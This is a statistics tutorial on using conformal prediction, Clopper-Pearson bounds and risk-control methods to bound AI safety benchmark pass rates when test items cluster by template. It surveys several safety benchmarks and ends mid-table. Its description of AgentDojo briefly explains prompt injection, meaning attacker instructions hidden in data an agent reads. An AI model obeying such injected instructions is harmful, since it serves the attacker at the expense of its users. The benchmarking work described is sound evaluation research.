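# Conformal Prediction and Confidence Bounds for AI Safety Benchmark Pass Rates When Test Items Are Dependent

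## Pass rates, two kinds of interval, and exchangeability

A safety benchmark is a set of test cases for an AI system, usually a language model, with a rule for deciding whether each response is acceptable. Developers run the system on every case, mark each response pass or fail, and publish the fraction of passes. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past results to construct a set or interval that contains a future result with a chosen probability. It doesn't require a model of how the results arise, which is useful for language models because nobody has a trustworthy probability distribution for their failures. It does assume that the results are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. But benchmark designers often write many test cases from one pattern, and results from the same pattern tend to agree. An interval that ignores this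 agreement can be much too narrow.

### What a benchmark run produces

Each test case in a benchmark is called an item. In a refusal benchmark, for example, an item might ask for help making a poison, and the model passes if it declines. Each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, and the headline score is the average over all n items. Software now does much of the grading. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers evaluations in which a program, often another language model, grades the responses.

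The average describes only the items in the run, but most readers of a safety score want to know about items that nobody ran. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, hypothetically infinite "super-population" of possible questions. The quantity of interest is the mean score over that population. For pass-or-fail items, this mean is the pass rate, which is the expected fraction of passes over a stated target population.

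*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the same two quantities. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the extra uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark. A checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that developers report an "observed rate" and use the word "probability" only for calibrated estimates.

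A bound on the pass rate matters because people act on the score. A developer that promises a pass rate of at least 95% has stronger evidence from 970 passes on 1,000 independent items than from 97 on 100, although the observed rate is 97% in both cases. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide for developers, deployers and third-party evaluators, lists procurement among the decisions that such evaluations inform. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors in place of bare scores, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In Europe, evaluations under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must be reproducible and have both internal and external validity, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A regulator needs an interval to tell how far the score might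 move on a fresh set of similar items, but the interval does not establish external validity, which means that results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

Developers also cite benchmark results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) limits this use to harms above a calculable rate. Above that rate, a clean result on a benchmark of feasible size moves belief toward safety by a factor that the developer can state in advance. Below it, no benchmark of feasible size does so, and the developer needs other evidence.

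Some safety papers already report intervals with their scores. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in multi-turn conversations, reports the rate of safe responses on five test suites of 500 to 1,400 dialogues. Nearly all of these rates have 95% Wilson intervals, a standard type of interval for proportions.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity, such as a pass rate, while a prediction interval is meant to contain a result that has not happened yet. Both can be computed from the same data, but their widths can differ greatly.

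Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, use an old data set that shows this well. In 1900 the students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn holding six balls, numbered 1 to 6, and put each ball back after noting its number. After every 100 draws they wrote down how often ball 1 had come up. Their first 19 counts, sorted from smallest to largest, were

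10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22.

Each count resembles a benchmark score, being the number of successes in 100 trials. The average of the 19 counts is 16.53 and their standard deviation *s* is about 3.3. If the counts follow a normal distribution, at least approximately, the textbook 95% intervals are

- for the long-run average: 16.53 ± *t* · *s* · √(1/n)
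- for the next count: 16.53 ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/n)

where n = 19 and *t* = 2.101, the value that the t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.5% of the time. R. A. Fisher gave the second formula in 1935. The arithmetic supports two different statements:

- With 95% confidence, the long-run average count lies between 14.9 and 18.1.
- With 95% confidence, the next count will be a whole number from 10 to 23.

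Both intervals contain their targets here, since the long-run average is 100/6, or 16.67, and the twentieth count was 16. The second interval is wider because of the extra 1 under its square root. As n grows, the first interval shrinks toward a point because the students learn the average more precisely. The second approaches a fixed width, since the next hundred draws will vary even if the average is known exactly. A conformal set for the next benchmark item likewise covers a single new result, so it does not bound the pass rate.

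In both cases, the 95% describes the procedure. Shafer and Vovk trace this reading to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937. Before anyone collects data, the method has a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains its target. Once the data are in, 95% need not be a fair betting rate for the particular interval. For example, a prediction set for a single pass-or-fail item is certain to be right if it contains both outcomes and certain to be wrong if it contains neither. A valid 95% method may produce sets of both kinds, as long as it errs no more than 5% of the time overall.

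### Exchangeability

Fisher's formula assumes independent counts from a normal distribution. Conformal prediction needs only the weaker assumption of exchangeability. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for each permutation σ of the indices, (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ). Equivalently, if the results were written on tiles and mixed in a bag, someone who saw the tiles but not their original order would have no reason to think any one order more likely than another.

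Independent results from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable results need not be independent. Suppose someone has two bent coins, one landing heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, picks one at random and tosses it twice. The probabilities are:

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First toss tails | 0.09 | 0.41 |

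The two tosses are exchangeable because heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, but they are far from independent. The second toss lands heads 50% of the time overall and 82% of the time after a first head (the 0.41 probability of two heads divided by the 0.50 probability of a first head), because the first head is evidence about which coin is being tossed.

Drawing items at random without replacement from a finite pool is another case. Each draw changes what is left, so the results depend on one another, but every order remains equally likely.

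Results can have the same individual distribution without being exchangeable. Suppose three items each pass with probability ½, where the first two are near-copies that always agree and the third is unrelated. The sequence pass, pass, fail has probability ¼, but pass, fail, pass has probability zero. Reordering changes the joint distribution, so the results are not exchangeable. Exchangeability fails because the dependence is uneven. Only the first two items share a source, whereas in the two-coin example every pair of tosses shares the same coin.

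### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, date the earliest versions to 1998 and 1999 and the "split" version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Samuel Wilks had studied tolerance regions, a related idea, in the 1940s. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the first book on conformal prediction, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005.

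The original method, full conformal prediction, refits the predictive model for every candidate value of the future result. Split conformal prediction fits the model once, on separate data, and takes much less computation. Write each example as a pair (X, Y), where X is what the analyst knows beforehand, such as the text of an item, and Y is the result to predict. Let α be the error rate the analyst will tolerate, e.g., 0.05 for 95% coverage. Split conformal prediction has four steps.

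1. Using data set aside for the purpose, choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when the result y looks more unusual for x. A common choice is the distance |y − f(x)| between the result and a model's prediction f(x).
2. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of n further examples. These examples are the calibration set.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold q. If k is greater than n, set q to infinity.
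4. For a new case X₍ₙ₊₁₎, the prediction set consists of every value y whose score s(X₍ₙ₊₁₎, y) is at most q.

If the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the true result with probability at least 1−α, which can be proved by counting ranks alone.

Let S₍ₙ₊₁₎ be the score of the new example with its true result. Since the analyst fixed the score function beforehand and applies it in the same way to every example, the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Suppose first that no two are equal. Every ordering of the scores is equally likely, so the new score has probability 1/(n+1) of taking each rank from smallest to largest.

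The prediction set contains the true result exactly when S₍ₙ₊₁₎ ≤ q. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below S₍ₙ₊₁₎, so that the new score is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. The probability of this is k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, the probability is at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1).

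The lower bound on coverage still holds when scores are tied. Breaking ties at random makes the ranks equally likely again. A new score with rank k or lower has at most k−1 calibration scores strictly below it, so it falls at or below the threshold, and ties can only increase coverage. When k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite, so the prediction set includes every possible value and always contains the true one.

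The n+1 also follows from the proof. The new score is one of n+1 scores, and taking the (1−α) quantile of the n calibration scores alone would leave it out of the count. With the extra place and the rounding up, the guarantee holds at every sample size. Without them, it would be only an approximation that improves with n.

The argument does not rely on independence, the shape of the distribution, or the quality of the model f. A bad model produces large scores and therefore wide sets, but the coverage still holds.

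This guarantee is called marginal coverage. It is the probability that the set contains the future result, averaged over both the new example and the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. If the scores in a particular calibration set happen to be unusually low, the threshold will be too low, and sets built from it will cover less than 1−α of future results. Draws with higher coverage offset this in the average.

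The coverage guarantee also depends entirely on exchangeability. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) applied standard conformal prediction to Australian electricity-use data, whose patterns change over time. For a substantial period, coverage fell far below the 90% target.

### A case with 19 results

Czuber's counts make a convenient calibration set. There is no covariate X, so the analyst can use a single number as the prediction for every count, as long as they choose it without looking at the 19 results. Based on the make-up of the urn, they can choose 100/6, or 16.67, which makes the nonconformity score of a count z equal to |z − 16.67|.

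The largest score is 6.67, for the count of 10. The next largest are 5.33, for the two counts of 22, and 4.67, for the two counts of 12. For 95% coverage, the rank is k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so q is the largest of the 19 scores, 6.67. The prediction set is every value within 6.67 of 16.67, or 10 to 23 in whole numbers. It contains the twentieth count, 16.

Fisher's formula, which assumes normality, gave the same whole numbers, 10 to 23. Shafer and Vovk get the same range without assuming normality. They use full conformal prediction and measure each count's distance from the average of all twenty counts, including the candidate.

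Lowering the confidence level to 90% reduces the rank to 18 and the threshold to 5.33, which narrows the set to the whole numbers from 12 to 22. At the 95% level with one fewer calibration count (n = 18), the rank is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19. There is no nineteenth score, so the set includes every possible value. An informative 95% set therefore requires at least 19 calibration counts.

A poor prediction makes the set wider. If the analyst had guessed 30 instead of 16.67, the largest score would have been 20, again from the count of 10, and the set would have run from 10 to 50. The guarantee of at least 95% would still hold, but the set would be nearly useless.

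### An invented benchmark

Suppose a refusal benchmark has 50 templates with 20 variants each, for a total of 1,000 items. A template is a pattern from which the designers generate several items by changing words, languages or details. For example, the variants of one template might all request stolen card numbers but give different reasons for asking. The developer runs the model once on each item, and the model passes 970.

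The 30 failures are not scattered. They all fall in three templates, here labelled A, B and C:

| Template | Items | Failures | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| C | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| The other 47 | 940 | 0 | 100% |
| All 50 | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

Suppose the developer publishes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate on all requests of this general kind. Miller gives the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, as √(p(1−p)/n) for n independent pass-or-fail items with an observed pass rate p. Here it is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate, from about 95.9% to 98.1%. The developer can then announce, with 95% confidence, that the pass rate is above 95%.

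Using another formula for a proportion barely changes the announced interval. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from about 95.7% to 97.9%. Both formulas treat the 1,000 items as independent, which the table makes hard to believe. If every item failed independently with probability 3%, about 23 of the 50 templates would contain at least one failure, but only three do. Under the same assumption, the probability that a given template would have 15 or more failures out of 20 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

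Miller's remedy, clustered standard errors, allows for correlation between results within a group, and on one reading-comprehension test it made the standard error about three times as large. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports under-coverage rates above 50% for intervals that ignore such correlation on benchmarks for agents that operate a computer. The developer's claim of 95.9% to 98.1% assumes that results are independent, which is the assumption these findings put most in doubt.

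## Stating the claim: the next item's result or the pass rate

With 970 passes on 1,000 items, the developer could claim that the model will probably pass the next item, or that its pass rate is probably above 95%. As with Czuber's counts, the first claim needs a prediction set and the second a confidence bound. The two are easy to confuse when results are pass or fail, because the pass rate is the probability that the model passes a randomly drawn item. The claims differ even if the 1,000 items are independent, as we assume for now, although the clump of failures in templates A, B and C suggests they are not.

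### What split conformal returns for pass or fail

Let the nonconformity score be 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The threshold q is one of the calibration scores, so it is also 0 or 1. If q is 0, the prediction set is {pass}. If q is 1, the set is {pass, fail}, which carries no information. (With very few items the threshold can also be infinite, which again gives {pass, fail}.)

The set is {pass} exactly when the number of passes is at least the rank k, or equivalently when passes/(n+1) is at least 1−α. On the invented benchmark, 970/1001 is about 0.969, which exceeds 0.95, so the set is {pass} at α = 0.05. At α = 0.03 the rank is 971, one more than the number of passes, so the set is {pass, fail}.

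The developer's set {pass} and its 95% coverage guarantee don't establish that the model passes at least 95% of items. Suppose the true pass rate is 94%. A run of 1,000 independent items then has about an 8% chance of producing the 951 passes needed for {pass}. The other 92% of runs give {pass, fail}, which always contains the next result. Overall coverage is 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.94, or about 99.5%, well above the guaranteed 95%. But whenever the set is {pass}, the next item has only a 94% chance of passing, so a developer who claimed a pass rate of at least 95% would be wrong in all of these runs.

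### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage achieved with the calibration set actually drawn. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this coverage follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution.

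The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues replaces each score with the fraction of the population whose score is at or below it. These fractions behave like independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the prediction set is the threshold's fraction, which is the k-th smallest of n such numbers and so has the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution.

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the rank is 951 and coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution, with a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. One calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 93.8%. With only 19 calibration results, the distribution is Beta(19, 1), which has the same mean but a much longer tail. One calibration set in twenty then gives coverage below 85.4%. Clustered items widen the distribution further.

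Because pass-or-fail scores have many ties, the Beta distribution gives only an upper bound on the chance of low coverage. Coverage is either the pass rate, when the prediction set is {pass}, or 1, when the set is {pass, fail}.

Vovk's theorem puts the same fact in binomial form. Choose α, which sets the rank k, and a tolerable miss rate E, both before seeing the data. If the results are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1−δ the calibration set gives a prediction set that misses at most a fraction E of future results, where

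δ = Σ C(n, j) Eʲ (1−E)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to n−k.

The sum is the probability of at most n−k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability E. A success here is a calibration score that falls in the most unusual fraction E of the population. The set misses too often only if the threshold is too low, and the threshold is too low only if there are at most n−k such scores.

With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and E = 0.06, δ is about 7.8%, so the developer can have 92% confidence that the set contains at least 94% of future results. To have 95% confidence that it contains at least 95%, the developer needs to use rank 962 (α = 0.039) instead of 951.

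Exchangeability is not enough for this theorem. Suppose a pool holds 20 items with different scores, and an analyst calibrates on 19 of them chosen at random. At α = 0.05 the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. With probability 1/20 the remaining item has the largest score in the pool, and the prediction set misses it. Marginal coverage is therefore 95%, but 5% of calibration sets have zero coverage. Under the Beta(19, 1) distribution, coverage near zero would almost never occur.

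### Why Vovk's theorem is not a confidence interval

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that several papers on the safety of robots and control systems mistakenly treat the theorem as a confidence interval for the failure rate. The two look alike because both have a confidence level and a bound on a probability. Coppola and Mazo explain the mistake with a calibration set of two items.

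Let b be the unknown failure rate. The two items have three possible outcomes:

| Calibration results | Probability | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | (1−b)² | {pass} if α ≥ 1/3, otherwise {pass, fail} |
| One passes, one fails | 2b(1−b) | {pass} if α ≥ 2/3, otherwise {pass, fail} |
| Both fail | b² | {pass, fail} for every α below 1 |

When α = 0.7, the set is {pass} unless both items fail, which happens with probability b² and makes the set {pass, fail}. For this α the theorem gives a confidence level of E², which means that with probability at least E², the set contains the next result at least a fraction 1−E of the time.

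This is true for every failure rate. If b is at most E, both {pass} and {pass, fail} meet the target, so it is always met. If b is greater than E, {pass} misses too often and only {pass, fail} meets the target. That set comes up with probability b², which is greater than E², so the theorem still holds.

For example, let E be 0.9 and let the true failure rate be 0.95. The theorem gives 81% confidence that the set covers at least 10% of future results. Suppose one calibration item passes and the other fails, so that the set is {pass}. It would be false to conclude, with 81% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 90%, and this conclusion would be false every time the set was {pass}. The 81% comes entirely from runs in which both items fail and the set is {pass, fail}.

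Coppola and Mazo confirmed this by simulation for 99 values of E, drawing 50,000 pairs of calibration items for each. When the failure rate was slightly above E, coverage reached its target only because of the uninformative set.

The analyst must fix α and E before seeing the calibration results. Coppola and Mazo's other objection is that a 2024 paper by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal lets both depend on those results. On the invented benchmark, an analyst would do the same by counting the 30 failures and then choosing α = 31/1001, the smallest value for which the set is {pass}. The theorem doesn't cover an α chosen this way.

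The set can still serve as a yes-or-no test if the developer fixes α and E in advance. With α = 0.039 and 1,000 independent items, the chance of getting {pass} is less than 5% if the true pass rate is below 95%, so the developer can treat {pass} as evidence that the pass rate is at least 95%. This is an ordinary binomial test that allows up to 38 failures. It is crude because it gives the same answer for 0 failures as for 38, and it doesn't give an interval.

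### The Clopper-Pearson bound for independent items

Coppola and Mazo recommend the standard methods for a binomial proportion instead. The most cautious of these in common use is the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934). For f failures on n independent items, its upper bound on the failure rate is the largest rate at which f or fewer failures would have probability at least δ. One minus this bound is a lower bound on the pass rate, with confidence 1−δ. Software usually computes the upper bound as the 1−δ quantile of the Beta(f+1, n−f) distribution.

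With 30 failures on 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.05%. If the items were independent, the developer could state with 95% confidence that the pass rate is at least 95.95%. The two-sided 95% interval for the pass rate is 95.7% to 98.0%, close to the Wilson interval.

The bound falls below the true failure rate b only when the observed number of failures is so low that, at rate b, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ. The bound is therefore below b in less than a fraction δ of runs. Unlike the misreading of Vovk's theorem, this argument holds for a bound that changes with the data, since a run with more failures gets a higher bound.

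Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) point out in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that the Wilson interval and several other popular intervals are not guaranteed to reach their stated confidence level. The Clopper-Pearson interval always reaches its stated level and often exceeds it.

The paper by Vincent and colleagues is among those that Coppola and Mazo criticise, because it presents the Clopper-Pearson bound as a special case of the conformal theorem. The criticism applies to the derivation. The paper's formula for the probability of failure is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which is valid for independent trials. This formula is easy to confuse with Vovk's, which gives the same value of E, 4.05%, when α = 31/1001 and δ = 0.05. Vovk noted the difference in 2012. His bound uses a preset number of errors, roughly the number expected at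 level α, whereas the bound from held-out data uses the number observed.

Even when no item fails, a claim about the pass rate requires more evidence than a prediction about the next item. With 19 passes on 19 items, the 95% conformal set for the next item is {pass}, but the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the pass rate is only 85.4%. Raising that bound to 95% takes 59 independent passes with no failures, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

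### When results are exchangeable but not independent

The Clopper-Pearson bound needs independent items, whereas marginal coverage needs only exchangeable ones. To see why in an extreme case, suppose a safety filter installs correctly nine times out of ten. The system passes every item if the filter is installed correctly and fails every item otherwise. A developer sets up one installation and runs 1,000 items on it.

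The results are exchangeable because they are all the same, so reordering them changes nothing. After 1,000 passes, the conformal prediction set is {pass}, and the next item on that installation also passes. After 1,000 failures, the set is {pass, fail}, and the next item fails. The set contains the next result in both cases, so coverage is 100%.

But "the pass rate" could now mean two things:

- the pass rate of this installation, which is either 100% or 0%
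- the pass rate over all installations, which is 90%

A thousand passes are strong evidence about the installation the developer tested, but they provide only one observation about installations in general, which is that one filter worked. The 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound from 1,000 passes is 99.7%, which is correct for the tested installation. If it is used as a bound on the rate over all installations, it is too high whenever the filter works, so it would be wrong in 90% of runs.

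More items on the same installation would not help bound the rate over all installations. The developer must test separate installations and count each as one result. If 59 independently chosen installations all worked, the bound would be 95%.

Shared factors usually have weaker effects. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses numerical scores from a normal distribution, where each score has variance σ² and each pair of scores has the same covariance ρ. The average of n such scores has variance ρ + (σ²−ρ)/n, which never falls below ρ however many items the developer runs. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average over 1,000 items is about 0.32, while the formula for independent items gives 0.03. A confidence interval for the overall mean from that formula would be far too narrow, but a split conformal interval for the next score keeps its marginal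 coverage. The next score shares the same factor as the others, so the developer doesn't need to know how unusual that factor is.

The same reasoning applies when one system prompt or one automatic grader affects a whole run. Anyone making a claim about the pass rate has to state whether the prompt and grader stay fixed or could vary. In the invented benchmark, each template affects only its own 20 items, so the results are not even exchangeable, and the pass rate needs a wider bound that allows for clusters.

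### Methods that control an error rate

A confidence bound describes a fixed system, but sometimes the developer can also adjust the system and wants a setting that is safe enough. Suppose a filter scores each response for harm and withholds those above a cutoff, and let λ be the filter's strictness. The loss on an item is 1 if a harmful response reaches the user and 0 otherwise, and the risk is the expected loss over the population of items. Three methods related to conformal prediction choose λ from calibration data to keep the risk at or below a limit α.

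**Risk-controlling prediction sets.** The method in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the risk at the chosen setting λ is at most α. It was designed for prediction sets, where a larger λ gives a larger set, but the argument also works for a filter.

The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting, then picks the least strict setting for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter setting, is below α. The method requires independent calibration items from the same distribution as future items. It also requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that a stricter setting never increases it.

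Monotonicity removes the need to correct for trying many settings. Unsafe settings are all less strict than the one where the true risk equals α, so the method can choose an unsafe setting only if the upper bound at that one setting is too low. This happens with probability at most δ.

Bates and colleagues begin with Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed loss. For 30 failures on 1,000 items, this gives an upper bound of 6.9% on the failure rate, compared with 4.05% from Clopper-Pearson, so the developer could not use Hoeffding's bound to claim a 95% pass rate even if the items were independent. Bates and colleagues say to always use the exact binomial bound when losses are only 0 or 1. For losses that can take values in between, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which becomes tighter when the losses vary little.

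**Learn then Test.** Making a filter stricter can raise or lower some error rates. For example, the share of wrong answers among those a system accepts can rise because a stricter cutoff also removes right answers. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the same kind of guarantee with confidence, but without the monotonicity condition. The data must still be independent draws from one distribution.

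For each setting on a list, the developer tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The developer keeps the settings that reject this hypothesis after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of settings. With 20 settings and δ = 0.05, a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. For α = 5%, a setting with 30 failures on 1,000 independent items would pass, because its p-value is about 0.0013. Alternatively, the developer can fix an order in advance, test each setting at the full level δ, and stop at the first one that does not pass.

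A developer who tests several systems and reports the best bound needs a similar correction. Vincent and colleagues simulated a robot hand with 20 candidate control plans and picked the plan with the lowest bound on its cost. Without a correction, the bound for the chosen plan failed more often than its stated error rate of 20%.

Learn then Test returns nothing if it finds no acceptable setting, which creates a problem much like the one in Coppola and Mazo's example. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies methods that certify a limit on the error among a language model's accepted answers. If such a method issues a certificate with probability P, its guarantee limits the chance that an issued certificate is wrong only to δ/P. When P is no larger than δ, every issued certificate could be wrong. In one simulation, the method issued a certificate in 0.4% of calibration draws, and 69%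 of those certificates were wrong. The overall failure rate was still far below the permitted 10%, because nearly all draws produced no certificate.

The excess of the true error over the target was usually small, typically 4% to 12% of the target. Still, a reader who sees only issued certificates needs to know how often the method would have issued one.

**Conformal risk control.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require only exchangeable data, but their guarantee is weaker. The expected loss on the next item is at most α, averaged over calibration sets as well as over the next item. The method chooses the least strict setting for which

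(n/(n+1)) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The extra term treats the next item as if it had the worst possible loss. If the developer knew all n+1 losses, they could choose the least strict setting with an average loss of at most α, and by exchangeability the next item would have an expected loss of at most α. The actual rule is at least as strict as this, and a stricter setting cannot increase the loss. For pass-or-fail losses the left side becomes (failures + 1)/(n+1), or 31/1001 on the invented benchmark. This is the split conformal condition again.

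A guarantee in expectation limits the average error over repeated calibrations, so a single calibration can still exceed the target. In one of the paper's experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for the share of tumour pixels that a model misses in medical images, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images, but a developer who calibrates once should still expect some variation around the average.

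The method also needs a monotone loss, and without one the risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can force a very strict setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one item to the data barely changes the risk at the chosen setting. Monotonicity is one way to obtain stability. Other work, including *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), relaxes the exchangeability assumption by weighting the calibration data.

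### From the sentence to the method

The wording of a claim largely determines which method to use. In the table, "independent" means independent draws from the same distribution as the future items, and the percentages are examples.

| Sentence wanted | Method | Type of guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The next result will be in this set." | Split conformal prediction | 95% on average over calibration sets | Exchangeable items |
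| "This set will contain at least 95% of future results." | Split conformal prediction with a stricter rank, fixed in advance | 95% confidence | Independent items |
| "The pass rate is at least 95%." | Clopper-Pearson bound | 95% confidence | Independent items |
| "The pass rate over all installations is at least 95%." | Clopper-Pearson bound with one result per installation | 95% confidence | Independently chosen installations |
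| "At this setting, the expected loss on the next item is at most 5%." | Conformal risk control | On average over calibration sets | Exchangeable items; bounded, monotone loss |
| "At this setting, the risk is at most 5%." | Risk-controlling prediction sets | 95% confidence | Independent items; monotone loss |
| "At this setting, the risk is at most 5%, although stricter settings may be worse." | Learn then Test | 95% confidence | Independent items; list of settings fixed in advance |

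## Finding the independent units in a benchmark

The developer has to decide what the independent units are before choosing a bound that allows for clusters. This depends on how the designers built the benchmark and on the population the claim covers.

### A procedure

If someone built the benchmark again by the same method, some ingredients would be new and others would stay the same. For the purposes of a claim, two items are dependent if they share an ingredient that would be new.

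Which ingredients would be new depends on the target population. There are at least four candidates:

- these exact items, so that only the model's random choices would differ
- new variants of the same templates
- new templates of the same general kind, with their own variants
- requests from real users

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the exact items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar items. The developer has to say whether "similar" means new variants or new templates.

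1. Write down the target population.
2. From the benchmark's documentation, list everything that two items can have in common, such as a template, a scenario, an attack or a grader.
3. For each common ingredient, ask whether a rebuilt benchmark would replace it. If so, the items that share it form a cluster. If not, it is a fixed condition, and the developer should state it with the result (e.g., "with this system prompt and this grader").
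4. If small clusters sit inside larger ones, use the largest ones that a rebuilt benchmark would replace.
5. If two groupings cut across each other, allow for both.
6. Check in the data whether failures bunch together within the clusters.

The data come last because safety benchmarks often produce few failures. If a model fails only three items out of 1,000, the failures may show no pattern even when the items are closely related.

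### What items share in five safety benchmarks

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions about short scenarios. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates by hand and filled their slots with different group labels to produce 58,492 examples. The examples come in sets of four because each scenario appears with and without the information needed to answer, and each version comes with a negative and a non-negative question.

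Most of the stereotypes in BBQ have at least two templates, to reduce the influence of any one phrasing. A model biased toward a stereotype may fail on more than one of its templates. For a claim about new stereotypes, the independent unit is therefore the stereotype, and there are fewer stereotypes than templates.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) covers harmful requests to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It has 110 base behaviours, such as ordering a forged passport, and presents each in four versions. The versions differ in whether the request is detailed or open-ended and whether it includes a hint about which tool to use first. The benchmark therefore has 440 tasks but only 110 distinct requests. The public test set has 264 tasks, or 66 base behaviours if the four versions of each stay together.

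Rewording and translation also multiply items. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model refuses unsafe instructions. It has 440 base instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and changes each one in 20 ways, which adds 8,800 instructions. The changes include slang, misspellings, and translation into languages such as Tamil and French. Models complied with some kinds of rewording much more often than others, so a reworded instruction provides some new information. But all 21 versions contain the same request, so the base instruction is the natural unit if the 20 kinds of rewording stay fixed.

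AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. According to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, three suppliers wrote roughly equal shares. Suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a new "seed" prompt, provided the variants were not essentially the same, and had to submit the templates they used. MLCommons can therefore cluster prompts by seed, but a reader who knows only the number of prompts cannot. If the claim extends to prompts from other suppliers, the benchmark has only three independent units, one per supplier.

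MLCommons drew the practice set and the confidential official set at random from one pool of prompts. If a model's developer has used neither set, the prompts in the two sets are exchangeable for that model. But variants of the same seed can appear in both sets, so a developer who trains on the practice prompts may also be training on close variants of the official ones.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the data an agent reads. The original version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which specify the attacker's goals, in four simulated environments. It paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, for a total of 629 pairs. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*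 (2026).

| Benchmark | Base material | Items | Likely independent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 325 templates | 58,492 | Stereotype |
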